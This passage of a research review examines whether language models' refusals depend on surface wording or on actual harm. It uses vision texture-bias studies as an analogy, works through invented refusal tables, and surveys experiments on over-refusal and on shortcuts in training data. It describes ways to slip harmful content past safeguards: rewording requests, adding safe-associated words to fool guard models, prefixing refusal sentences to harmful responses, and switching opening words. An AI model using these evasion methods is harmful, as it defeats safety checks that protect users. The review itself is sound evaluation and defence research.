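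*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions from which the refusal direction had been removed, in English and five other languages. In most of the non-English cases, safety training protected users less than in English and reduced the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests more. Part of that reduction came from vaguer answers rather than refusals, so it does not measure over-refusal alone. Both results would be expected if the models were less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. If the other languages only weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing, the models should protect users less but also lose less helpfulness to needless caution.

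## How to measure what a model relies on

The three views differ partly because the experiments behind them measure different things. Zhang and colleagues changed single words and found clear effects on refusal, while Gondil raised the level of harm and found large effects. Both results can be right. Vision researchers have had a similar dispute over texture, and much of it stems from the difference between preference and reliance. Preference is which cue a model follows when two cues conflict, and reliance is how much removing a cue reduces the model's performance.

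### The dispute over texture bias

The original cue-conflict test measured which cue a model prefers. When shown an image with the shape of one object and the texture of another, ResNet-50 usually named the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that this preference does not show that the network relies on texture. A network may follow texture in these images because they contain more texture than shape, yet rely on something else to classify ordinary photographs.

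They have three objections to the test itself. Style transfer copies more than texture, so an image with the "texture" of a clock can also contain a clock's colours and pieces of its outline. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network many more places to detect it. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

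Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that keeps edges.
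- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people and a range of networks then named the objects. The people chose from an alphabetical list of words rather than icons, and each person saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
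|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Removing texture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, a smaller drop than we would expect if it relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape. Training also matters, since the same network trained with a modern procedure lost far less accuracy when the small parts of images were scrambled. CLIP ViT, which was trained on images paired with captions, had the results closest to people's.

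However, the alterations did not remove the cues equally. Burgert and colleagues measured their effects on 800 images and found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network may still classify images well with half of a cue, so the 80 per cent and the 28 per cent are not strictly comparable. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could cause errors unrelated to shape.

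Part of the 2018 conclusion also holds. ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the object was split into nine shuffled pieces, so it relied rather little on the object's overall outline. The disagreement is mostly about whether the small features it uses are textures or object parts.

Removal tests can miss a cue when another cue can replace it. If a network can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its outline, removing only one of them does not lower its accuracy. Removing cues in combination solves this problem. When Burgert and colleagues did this, networks performed best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only colour.

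Reliance also varied with the kind of image. Removing texture reduced the same network design's accuracy much more when it had learned to classify aerial and satellite images, and removing colour reduced it more on most of the medical collections. A measurement of reliance therefore applies to a model on a particular kind of input. A language model could likewise depend on wording for requests about one topic and hardly at all for another.

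### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Kim and colleagues think it is useful to ask which cue a network prefers, but they object to how the original test scores it. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has a shape bias of 80 per cent. A network that gets 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures right has the same score, although it recognises both ten times as often.

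A rising ratio can therefore be mistaken for progress. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes designed to mislead it. The strongest version of one such method raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 74 per cent. But on Kim and colleagues' measure, the network's sensitivity to shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its sensitivity to texture also fell.

That measure uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its possible answers:

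sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct label)

Kim and colleagues score a model by how high it ranks the correct label, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. They calculate this separately for pictures that contain only outlines and pictures that contain only texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. But the two sets show different objects, chosen because shape identifies them well (an hourglass) or texture does (a strawberry), so the scores may not be this close for objects in general.

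They also object that the conflict test counts only the experiment's 16 categories, although ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat" because rabbits are not on the list. With every class allowed, ordinary CNNs matched the shape in 4 per cent of conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. Restricting the answers raised these figures to 20 and 30 per cent. For ResNet-50, though, the ratio changed little, from just under 20 per cent to 22 per cent.

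People also have trouble with the images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 participants to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. The participants named 78 per cent of the shapes correctly but only 42 per cent of the textures. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. On the new pictures, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. People's strong preference for shape in the original test may therefore partly reflect their difficulty in identifying the textures.

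Kim and colleagues also tested the rival measures on networks whose training should have made them rely more on shape, including networks trained on repainted photographs. Their measure detected the expected shift, but Burgert and colleagues' did not. This is some evidence for the newer measure, although Kim and colleagues decided which shifts to expect.

The results contradict each other less than the papers' titles do. ResNet-50 can follow texture when it conflicts with shape, lose only a fifth of its accuracy when texture is weakened, and recognise some objects from either cue alone. The same could be true of harm and wording in a language model.

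### Conflict and removal tests for refusal

A conflict test for refusal needs harmless requests in alarming words and harmful requests in plain words. A model that relies on harm answers the harmless requests and refuses the harmful ones, while a model that relies on wording does the reverse. XSTest's safe prompts supply many of the harmless requests. Plainly worded harmful requests are harder to find in the standard collections. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench repeat the same openly alarming phrases, and that over 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-duplicates.

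Removal tests take out one cue and keep the other. Zhang and colleagues replaced an alarming word with a synonym and tried to keep the request the same. The tests in *DeShortcut-Align* and in Xue and colleagues' work removed the harm and kept much of the wording. These tests share the weaknesses of removal tests on images. Swapping one word leaves the topic, the grammar and any other alarming words in place, so a small drop in refusal could mean either that wording matters little or that the swap changed little of the wording.

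Backup cues can also mislead tests of refusal. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a request is clearly harmful or contains a word from a certain list. Adding a listed word to a harmless request would cause a refusal, but removing the listed words from clearly harmful requests would have no effect. A researcher who ran only the second test could wrongly conclude that the model ignores vocabulary, so researchers need to vary both harm and wording.

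### A two-by-two table

The simplest design that varies both has four groups of requests. These refusal rates are invented:

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Benign | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Four numbers summarise the table:

harm effect = ((0.95 − 0.40) + (0.75 − 0.05)) ÷ 2 = 0.625

wording effect = ((0.95 − 0.75) + (0.40 − 0.05)) ÷ 2 = 0.275

interaction = (0.95 − 0.75) − (0.40 − 0.05) = −0.15

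share of conflict cases decided by harm = (0.75 + (1 − 0.40)) ÷ 2 = 0.675

On average, harm raises the refusal rate by 62.5 percentage points, more than twice as much as alarming wording does. The size of each effect depends on which requests the researchers chose, so this doesn't show that the model relies on harm twice as much as on wording. With extremely harmful requests and mildly alarming words, the harm effect would probably be larger and the wording effect smaller. Comparing a half-removed texture with an almost fully removed shape has the same problem. Testing several levels of each cue would help, because researchers could then see how much extra harm has the same effect as a given change in wording.

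The average wording effect of 27.5 points combines a 20-point effect on harmful requests with a 35-point effect on benign ones. A developer would want both figures, because the first matters for harmful compliance and the second for over-refusal. The average also does not show whether the model is treating a word as reasonable evidence of intent.

The interaction is negative, which means that wording makes less difference to harmful requests than to benign ones. A ceiling alone can produce this, since a refusal rate of 0.75 can rise by at most 0.25. One check is to compare odds, the number of refusals per answered request. Alarming wording multiplies the odds by about 6.3 for harmful requests (from 3 to 19) and by about 12.7 for benign ones (from 1/19 to 2/3). The effect on benign requests is larger on this scale too, so the ceiling does not fully explain the difference.

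The interaction also helps test the third view. If wording only determined whether a model acted on harm it had recognised, wording should matter mainly for harmful requests, and the interaction should be positive. But Gemma-2 2B refused commands and statements most often, both for harmful and for benign requests. Klerings and colleagues interpret this as a sign that grammatical form contributes to refusal independently of content.

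**Share decided by harm.** This is the nearest equivalent of shape bias, and it has a similar defect. It depends only on the difference between the two effects:

share = 0.5 + (harm effect − wording effect) ÷ 2

A second model might refuse 45 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of benign ones, whatever their wording. Its harm effect would be 0.35, its wording effect 0, and its share again 0.675. It would answer more than half of the harmful requests, whereas the model in the table reacts to wording but refuses many more harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score 0.5, as would one that refused nothing. Publishing all four refusal rates lets readers tell these models apart.

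Kwon's pre-registered test had this two-by-two form. Kwon repeated it on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses fewer harmful requests than the first model, and found a refusal rate of 66 per cent with alarming words and 59 per cent without. This suggests a small effect that the ceiling had hidden in the first model, but with groups of 120, the seven-point gap could easily be chance.

### Training on two linked features, then separating them

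The same four-cell layout can show which of two cues a model learns when its training data do not separate them. For example, researchers trained a language model to give one label to code with Spanish text and another to English prose, so language and content both predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two cues point to different labels. The model mostly assigned labels by language.

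They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, linking each pair both ways round. The features included tone, sentence structure, capital letters, a single planted word and whether a passage gave harmful advice. Most of the work used the small model Qwen3-1.7B. For every pair they measured how strongly the trained model favoured one feature over the other, then looked for a single strength value for each feature that would account for the results:

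advantage of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

This works like a chess rating, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. When the researchers left out a pair and predicted its winner from the other pairs, they were right 92.4 per cent of the time. Language and replacing letters with digits were among the strongest features. Harmful advice, lying and flattery were among the weakest, although harmful advice was more competitive in a 27-billion-parameter model.

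That ranking somewhat supports the wording view, because a model whose training examples differed in both harm and style would tend to learn style. The researchers also trained models to refuse when given one kind of passage and comply when given the other. When one feature was clearly stronger, refusal followed the same feature as the label classifier more than 90 per cent of the time.

But the setup favours surface cues more than ordinary safety training does. The two features were perfectly linked during training, whereas real safety data contain some harmful requests in plain wording and some harmless ones in alarming wording. Adding a third cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, was enough for the model to classify the fourth cell correctly in 69 per cent of pairs. The model tended to fail when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of the failures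 involved features such as lying.

Explicitly telling the model which feature to classify by also usually moved it towards that feature, which suggests that the ranking is partly a default. A language model wrote the passages, and the researchers only spot-checked them. They put the chance that their overall account is correct at about 80 per cent.

### When averages hide changes in single requests

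Even a full two-by-two table reports averages, which can stay the same while many individual responses change. If a rewording makes the model refuse ten prompts it had answered and answer ten it had refused, the refusal rate does not change.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reworded each of 370 harmful requests in four ways, including a paraphrase and a translation, and gave every model exactly the same text. To reword the requests, they mostly used machine translation and fixed rules rather than a chat model, which might refuse to reword a harmful request or soften it.

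The average refusal rate stayed between 75 and 82 per cent across the five versions. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording reduced harmful compliance. Yet between 5 and 13 per cent of requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one rewording. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 14.9 per cent of requests in the original wording and no more than that in any single rewording, but it complied with 27.8 per cent in at least one of the five versions.

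To check whether the extra failures came just from having five tries, Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models the original wording five times, on a setting that minimises random variation. None of the 370 requests went from a safe response to a harmful one. So the extra failures came from the changes in wording, at least in those two models and on that setting.

Rewording also changed responses to harmless requests. Among XSTest's safe prompts, 6 to 18 per cent were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. Rewording therefore seems to turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. But the safe prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

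*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the topic problem by building each set of prompts around one task. Each of its 115 sets has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. A model counts as safe on a set only if it answers all three main versions safely. This is stricter than averaging, because a model that is safe on 90 per cent of each version could be safe on all three in anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent of the sets. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on complete sets more often.

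These sets vary intent and hold the task constant, but they do not fully separate intent from wording, because a malicious version has to state or imply a bad purpose, which usually takes different words. Zhou and colleagues varied the wording and tried to hold the intent constant. A better test would make both kinds of change to the same requests.

### What a sound test of refusal would need

Such a test would use four versions of each task: a harmful and a benign request, each in alarming and in plain wording. Every model would receive the same text. The researchers should not pick tasks by how one of the models responds, because that builds that model's habits into the test. The test by Burgert and colleagues has this problem to some degree, since most of their photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence.

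The most important addition would be human labels for the reworded requests. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether each rewording kept the original intent. It approved 92 to 94 per cent of the rewordings for three of the methods and 82 per cent for the fourth. The same model also graded the answers, so a single flaw in it could affect both results. A person checked 185 of the answers, but not the rewordings. Uppaal and colleagues used four human annotators, who almost always agreed that the versions in a set shared a topic and had the intended purpose.

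For a two-by-two test, people would need to rate separately how much damage a full answer could do, how likely the user is to have a harmful purpose, and how alarming the wording sounds. The alarming and plain versions of a request should match on the first two ratings and differ on the third. Each rater should see only one version of a request, as in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, so that remembering another version does not influence the rating. Researchers should also report how well the raters agree. If raters disagree about whether two requests are equally harmful, a model's treating them differently is weak evidence of a mistake.

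Besides refusing or complying, a model can give general information, offer a safer alternative or answer only part of a request. Grading every answer as "refused" or "complied" therefore distorts the result, much as limiting an image classifier to 16 categories does. Uppaal and colleagues distinguish refusals, general answers on the original topic, concrete answers to a safer version of the task, and direct answers.

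Searching for stock refusal phrases is even less reliable. Jordan found that it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 per cent when the judged rate was 20.9, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5 it gave 7.0 per cent when the judged rate was 11.5, because that model tended to decline conversationally. In commercial products, researchers would also need to count blocks by guard models separately from the model's own refusals.

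Refusal rates alone would still not show whether the third view is correct. For open-weight models, researchers could also run a harm probe on the same four versions. Alarming words would be equally common in the harmful and benign requests, so a probe that had only learned to detect those words would do no better than guessing at telling them apart.

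## Whether the training data cause the reliance on wording

Wording has some effect on refusal, but that does not show what causes the effect. The usual explanation is that models learn it from safety training data, in which harmful requests are thought to come mostly in recognisably harmful wording. If so, training the same model in the same way on data in which wording and harm varied independently would make it depend less on wording.

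Counting words or sentence types in a training set can show whether a cue is associated with refusal in that data, and testing a trained model can show whether it makes the mistakes we would expect from those counts. Comparing models that learned from different data gives slightly stronger evidence, but the models usually differ in other ways. The best evidence comes from changing the data and retraining the model with everything else kept the same, as Geirhos and Michaelis did when they repainted the images in ImageNet. Few studies of refusal have done this.

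### Commands and questions in open training sets

Most companies keep their safety data private, so researchers can examine it directly for only a few open models. Klerings and colleagues examined the data used to train Olmo-3, Tulu-3 and Apertus after pretraining. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. The table gives the percentage of commands at each stage of training.

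| Model family | First stage (imitation) | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87 | 81 | 84 |
| Tulu-3 | 73 | 82 | 60 |
| Apertus | 59 | 81 | none |

The large share of commands in these counts does not by itself explain why models refuse harmful commands more reliably than the same requests in some other forms. Commands would create a shortcut only if they were paired with refusals more often than questions are. The opposite seems to be true in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, where the safety examples contained a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data.

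In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 prompts, 100 are harmful. Commands make up 60 per cent of the harmful prompts and 87 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Commands | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts | 783 | 117 |
| Share that the model should refuse | 7% | 25% |

A model that picked up this link would refuse questions more readily than commands, but Klerings and colleagues measured the opposite. Their explanation is that the many commands in the rest of the data outweigh the more balanced safety examples. That could happen if the model learns to handle requests mainly from commands, and refusal then becomes attached to whatever the commands activate in the model. This mechanism differs from the one in ImageNet, where texture did predict the label, and it cannot be tested with the counts.

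Comparing the three families does not support the explanation either. Apertus has the most balanced first-stage data, yet Apertus 8B had the largest increase in harmful compliance of all 16 models, though three families are too few to settle the question. The counts also cover only two grammatical properties, commands versus questions and active versus passive voice, so they leave out several of the forms the researchers tested.

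### Why training would favour the easier cue

When two cues predict the right answer equally well, a network may still rely on one more than the other. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simpler cue. It can lead to gradient starvation, in which the network already gets the training examples right using the simple cue, so hardly any error is left from which to learn the other.

A very small invented classifier shows both effects:

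score = a × word + b × harm

probability of refusal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

An alarming word is easy to detect, so the word cue is +3 when such a word is present and −3 when it is absent. Harm is harder to detect, so the harm cue is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. In the training data, every harmful request contains an alarming word and no harmless request does. The weight on the word cue, a, and the weight on the harm cue, b, both start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its cue and to the remaining error, so a grows three times as fast as b.

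When a reaches 1.5 and b reaches 0.5, a harmful training request scores 5, and the model refuses it 99.3 per cent of the time. The error has fallen from 50 per cent to 0.7 per cent, so learning has nearly stopped. The word contributes 4.5 of the 5 points. A harmful request in plain words scores −4, and the model refuses it 1.8 per cent of the time, but it refuses a harmless request with an alarming word 98.2 per cent of the time. If harm had been the only cue, b would have had to reach 5 for the same confidence.

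Suppose that developers replace one example in 20 with a request in which the cues conflict and the correct answer follows harm. The classifier gets nearly all of these requests wrong, so together they contribute almost eight times as much to the learning signal as the other 95 per cent of examples. These requests lower a and raise b. This kind of shortcut is therefore most likely where the data contain almost no exceptions.

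The result also depends on harm being the weaker signal. If pretraining has already made harm as easy to detect as a word, the two weights grow together.

*DeShortcut-Align* applies these ideas to safety training. The researchers followed a reasoning model through reinforcement learning and recorded its reward, its over-refusal and its dependence on the chat template, the fixed text that a chat program wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. They measured this dependence by how much less often the model handled harmful requests safely once the template was gone. They describe three phases:

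- Up to about step 40, the reward rose quickly, and so did over-refusal and dependence on the template.
- From step 40 to about step 100, dependence on the template fell and the reward was already near its maximum, but over-refusal kept rising. The researchers take this as a shift towards sensitive words.
- After step 100, the reward levelled off near 1, and the signal that drives learning became very weak.

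The evidence for the second phase is indirect. Rising over-refusal could mean that the model reacts to sensitive words or that it refuses more of everything. The standard version of this training seems to have used only harmful prompts. If so, a model could earn the full reward by always refusing, without using any cue. The test with matched harmless requests, in which the trained model refused or hedged on 95 per cent, is more direct but does not show when the habit formed.

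The third phase has a simpler explanation than starvation. In the method the researchers used (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If all four answers to a prompt earn the full reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens whether the model refuses because of harm or because of wording.

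The researchers also offer a mathematical account, which they call heuristic. They argue that correct answers in mathematics vary too much for a simple rule to produce them, while correct answers in safety training are nearly identical refusals, which a simple rule can produce. This is a plausible reason for safety training to go wrong more easily. However, the account assumes that the shortcut feature hardly varies between prompts. Such a feature could lead a model to refuse everything, but the model could not use it to identify which prompts contain an alarming word.

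### Guard models

Guard models are this field's closest match to image classifiers. They learn from labelled examples to output a label, and some of their training sets are public. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that judge a chatbot's response rather than the user's request.

In two widely used training sets, almost no refusals are labeled "harmful". WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of them, 10,651, are refusals, and all of these are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This is probably because developers tend to get the harmless responses from safety-trained models, which refuse, and the harmful ones from models without safety training, which don't. A guard can therefore learn that refusal language means a safe response, although a response can open with a refusal and then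 give the harmful content.

To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful responses without changing anything else. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. They did the same with three control sentences. One introduced the requested information, one remarked that the topic involved safety, and one stated that Paris is the capital of France.

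| Guard model | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal sentence (%) | Verdicts changed by a control sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

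Adding a sentence in front of harmful content, unlike rewording a request, leaves the content as harmful as before, so the new verdict is plainly a mistake. The effect is also more than a reaction to one keyword. A fragment of the sentence with no refusal in it changed none of WildGuard's verdicts, a bare refusal changed 5 per cent, the full sentence changed 21 per cent, and a version with an apology changed 38 per cent.

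The guards trained on the two lopsided datasets made the most mistakes, as the data explanation predicts, but the comparison with the Aegis2 guards is imperfect. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject. These teach a guard that a safe response need not be a refusal, but they don't directly teach it that a harmful response can contain a refusal. The guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain any guard on altered data. Four other guards, from the LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard families, changed between 6 and 18 per cent of their verdicts, but their makers have not published the distribution of their training labels.

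Feng and colleagues propose a fix that does not change the training data. Using 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had misled a guard, they identified the attention heads and neurons most responsible and switched them off permanently. These made up between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the heads and neurons they considered. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered responses barely changed. The guards that also classify whether a response is a refusal could still do so about as well as before. The shortcut is thus partly separate from the ability to recognise a refusal, which makes it easier to remove but does not show how it arose.

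Guards that judge the user's request have a similar problem with vocabulary. Tasawong and colleagues scored each word in WildGuard's training prompts by how strongly it went with a label:

association = p(word and label) × log(p(label given word) ÷ p(label))

The strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and words common in questions. Safe prompts in this set tend to be questions, and harmful ones tend to be commands. The counts for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 do not show this link between form and label.

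The researchers then built meaningless prompts by stringing together words associated with harm. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, rejected these prompts more often than strings of random words, and the more harm-related words the prompts contained, the more of them the guards rejected. The researchers also added up to 100 words associated with safety to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. WildGuard then wrongly accepted 20 of these prompts, and NemoGuard 135.

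For WildGuard, 20 out of 683 is a small effect for so many added words. Its results on XSTest also limit how much keywords can explain. XSTest's harmful prompts contain more words associated with safety (36 per cent) than with harm (14 per cent), so a guard that mostly counted words would let them through, but WildGuard caught 91.5 per cent of them.

Tasawong and colleagues also shuffled the words of each prompt and ran the guard again to estimate what the keywords alone contributed, then subtracted this estimate from the guard's original output. With the full correction for words associated with harm, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful rose from 69 to 75 per cent, but the share of harmful prompts that the guard caught fell from 94 to 86 per cent. The words help to identify harmful prompts, and removing their contribution after training does not give the guard a better way to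 do so.

Probes that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations can depend on vocabulary even more. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that such probes had a perfect score of 1.0 for ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones, but scored below 0.10 once the researchers removed lexical cues. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were now ranking harmless prompts above malicious ones almost every time. The removal may therefore have shifted the probes' outputs for malicious prompts toward "harmless", rather than only removing a useful cue.

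### Opening words and positions

Some of the cues that models learn are not even weak evidence of harm. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images and had learned to refuse from the VLGuard dataset. More than 80 per cent of the dataset's safe queries began with the same question word, and only unsafe queries began with "share".

A LLaVA model trained on this data refused nearly all of VLGuard's unsafe queries in their original wording. When the researchers rephrased the queries to begin with the word common in safe ones, the harmful compliance rate was 29 per cent with one try, more than 50 per cent with three, and close to 90 per cent with more tries. Paraphrases that did not begin with that word had little effect, so rewording alone did not cause the compliance. Starting harmless queries with a word associated with refusal produced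 needless refusals.

Both errors are in the direction expected from the counts, which is some of the best correlational evidence that the training data cause the reliance on wording. A second dataset, SPA-VL, fits this explanation less well, because most of its queries begin with the same question word, which appears with both refusals and answers.

Chen and colleagues address the problem with machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to pair certain queries with a refusal. Without a refusal label, the model has no refusal to link an opening word to. They report that this reduced harmful compliance by up to 60 per cent and unnecessary refusals by more than 84 per cent. We would expect this result if pairing queries with refusals creates the problem. But unlearning changes what the model learns to do as well as which examples it sees, so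 the result doesn't isolate the effect of the data's wording.

The same kind of mistake occurs in defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. Developers use examples labelled benign or malicious to train models to ignore such instructions. Li and colleagues found in January 2026 that the resulting models reacted to a passage's position in the prompt and to single tokens, and so rejected harmless content. Position can be a good predictor in training if the attacks there usually come last, but it does not show whether an instruction is malicious. As in the guard studies, the defended models learned from explicit labels, and high success rates against attacks concealed the problem.

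### Studies that change the data

The work on guards and opening words connects mistakes in finished models to patterns in their training sets. A few experiments instead control the training data. In the simplest, Kim and Kim tied refusal to an arbitrary word.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on sentence structure in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They built 21,606 training examples about facts, such as which country a city is in or what genre a book belongs to. Each type of fact always had its own sentence structure, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, then asked the models about one type of fact using another type's structure.

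Accuracy dropped from 93 to 42 per cent in the smallest model, from 92 to 51 in the middle one and from 94 to 40 in the largest. The models also kept giving the learned answer when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the structure. In the largest model, accuracy on these prompts was 93 per cent, about the same as with synonyms, so the structure had come to matter more than some of the words that carried the meaning.

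The researchers designed the link between structure and topic, so their experiment is much stronger evidence about cause than a count in an existing dataset. Training a second set of models on the same facts with the structures mixed would make the evidence stronger still. Because the task was recalling facts, the experiment shows that language models can learn this kind of shortcut from fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on one.

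Shaib and colleagues studied refusal in a separate case study, but without controlling the training data. They took sentence patterns from training tasks that never call for a refusal and added them to 1,000 harmful requests. Adding one pattern from reasoning exercises before the requests lowered the refusal rate of OLMo-2 7B from 40 to 2.5 per cent. However, patterns from a set of mathematics tasks raised refusal in eight of ten comparisons. If a model associated the structure of refusal-free tasks with answering, both kinds of pattern should have lowered refusal. The added sentence also gives the model a second task, which could distract it from the request whatever the sentence's grammar. The researchers also tested commercial models, but call those results speculative because they don't know the models' training data.

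Klerings and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, because it altered only the safety examples. They trained the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of Tulu-3's first-stage data. One model's training data had no safety examples, while another's had a small number, all worded as commands. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests within ten tries, both for commands and for the form with the highest rate.

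| Safety examples in training | Commands (%) | Form with the highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 90 |
| Commands only | 0 | 85 |

Safety examples worded as commands taught the model to refuse harmful commands but hardly changed how it responded to requests in the other form. Safety examples in varied forms removed most of the difference. So the wording of the safety data affects which requests this model refuses. The earlier puzzle about the counts therefore matters less, because a model can learn to refuse requests in one form but not in another even if commands in general don't predict refusal.

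The table is also evidence that the safety data are not the only cause. The two forms were already 52 points apart in the model trained without safety examples, and training on commands widened the gap to 85 points.

### Pretraining, training method and model size

The gap that existed without safety examples must come from pretraining or from the ordinary examples in the first stage. The pretraining text may include refusals by earlier chatbots, many of them in reply to commands, though nobody has checked this for Llama. A model with no safety training may also give less harmful answers to some forms of request, in which case part of the gap doesn't come from refusals.

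Removing the chat template also helps show what safety training adds. *DeShortcut-Align* measured how much safety three models lost without the template, both before and after safety training. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 |
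| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

The two DeepSeek models began to rely on wording when they were given safety training. Qwen3-4B already did so, because of either pretraining or its developer's later training, and more safety training barely changed this. Whether the experiment implicates the safety data could therefore depend on which model is tested.

The training method also matters. When the researchers trained the 7B model with PPO, another form of reinforcement learning, it lost 17.4 points without the template, compared with 6.5 for GRPO with the same reward. As with random cropping in image classifiers, a routine training choice changed how much the network relied on a cue. For Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, Klerings and colleagues found differences between grammatical forms after the first stage. Later stages widened the differences for some forms and narrowed them for others.

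Model size has no consistent effect on the reliance on wording. GuardReasoner's two versions were trained on the same data, and a refusal sentence misled the smaller one 6 percentage points more often on average across the tests. The gap was about 7 points in each of the other two guard families with two sizes. But in Shaib and colleagues' experiment, the largest model lost the most accuracy when the structure changed, and among Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3.5 models, adding an alarming word raised the refusal rate most in the largest. A larger model may represent harm better, but it can also learn a regularity in its training data more thoroughly, and these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

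## Training on varied wording

Geirhos and Michaelis repainted photographs in random styles so that texture no longer predicted the label. For refusal, the counterpart would be training data in which wording doesn't predict whether the model should refuse. For every kind of wording, this would hold:

p(wording | harmful) = p(wording | harmless)

One procedure was enough for photographs because it could repaint every image without changing its label. Safety data probably contain too few harmful requests in plain wording and too few harmless requests in alarming wording, and each gap needs its own remedy. Style augmentation addresses the first by rewording harmful requests and keeping refusal as the correct answer. For the second, contrast data keep the alarming words but make the request harmless, so the model should help.

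### Why one remedy can worsen the other error

Suppose a training set has 100 harmful requests, 90 of them with alarming wording, and 900 harmless ones, 10 of them with alarming wording. For each kind of wording, the table shows what share of the examples the model should refuse, before and after developers add examples to the set.

| Training set | Alarming wording (%) | Plain wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
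| Original | 90 | 1 |
| 80 harmful requests in plain wording added | 90 | 9 |
| 80 harmless requests in alarming wording added | 50 | 1 |
| Both added | 50 | 9 |

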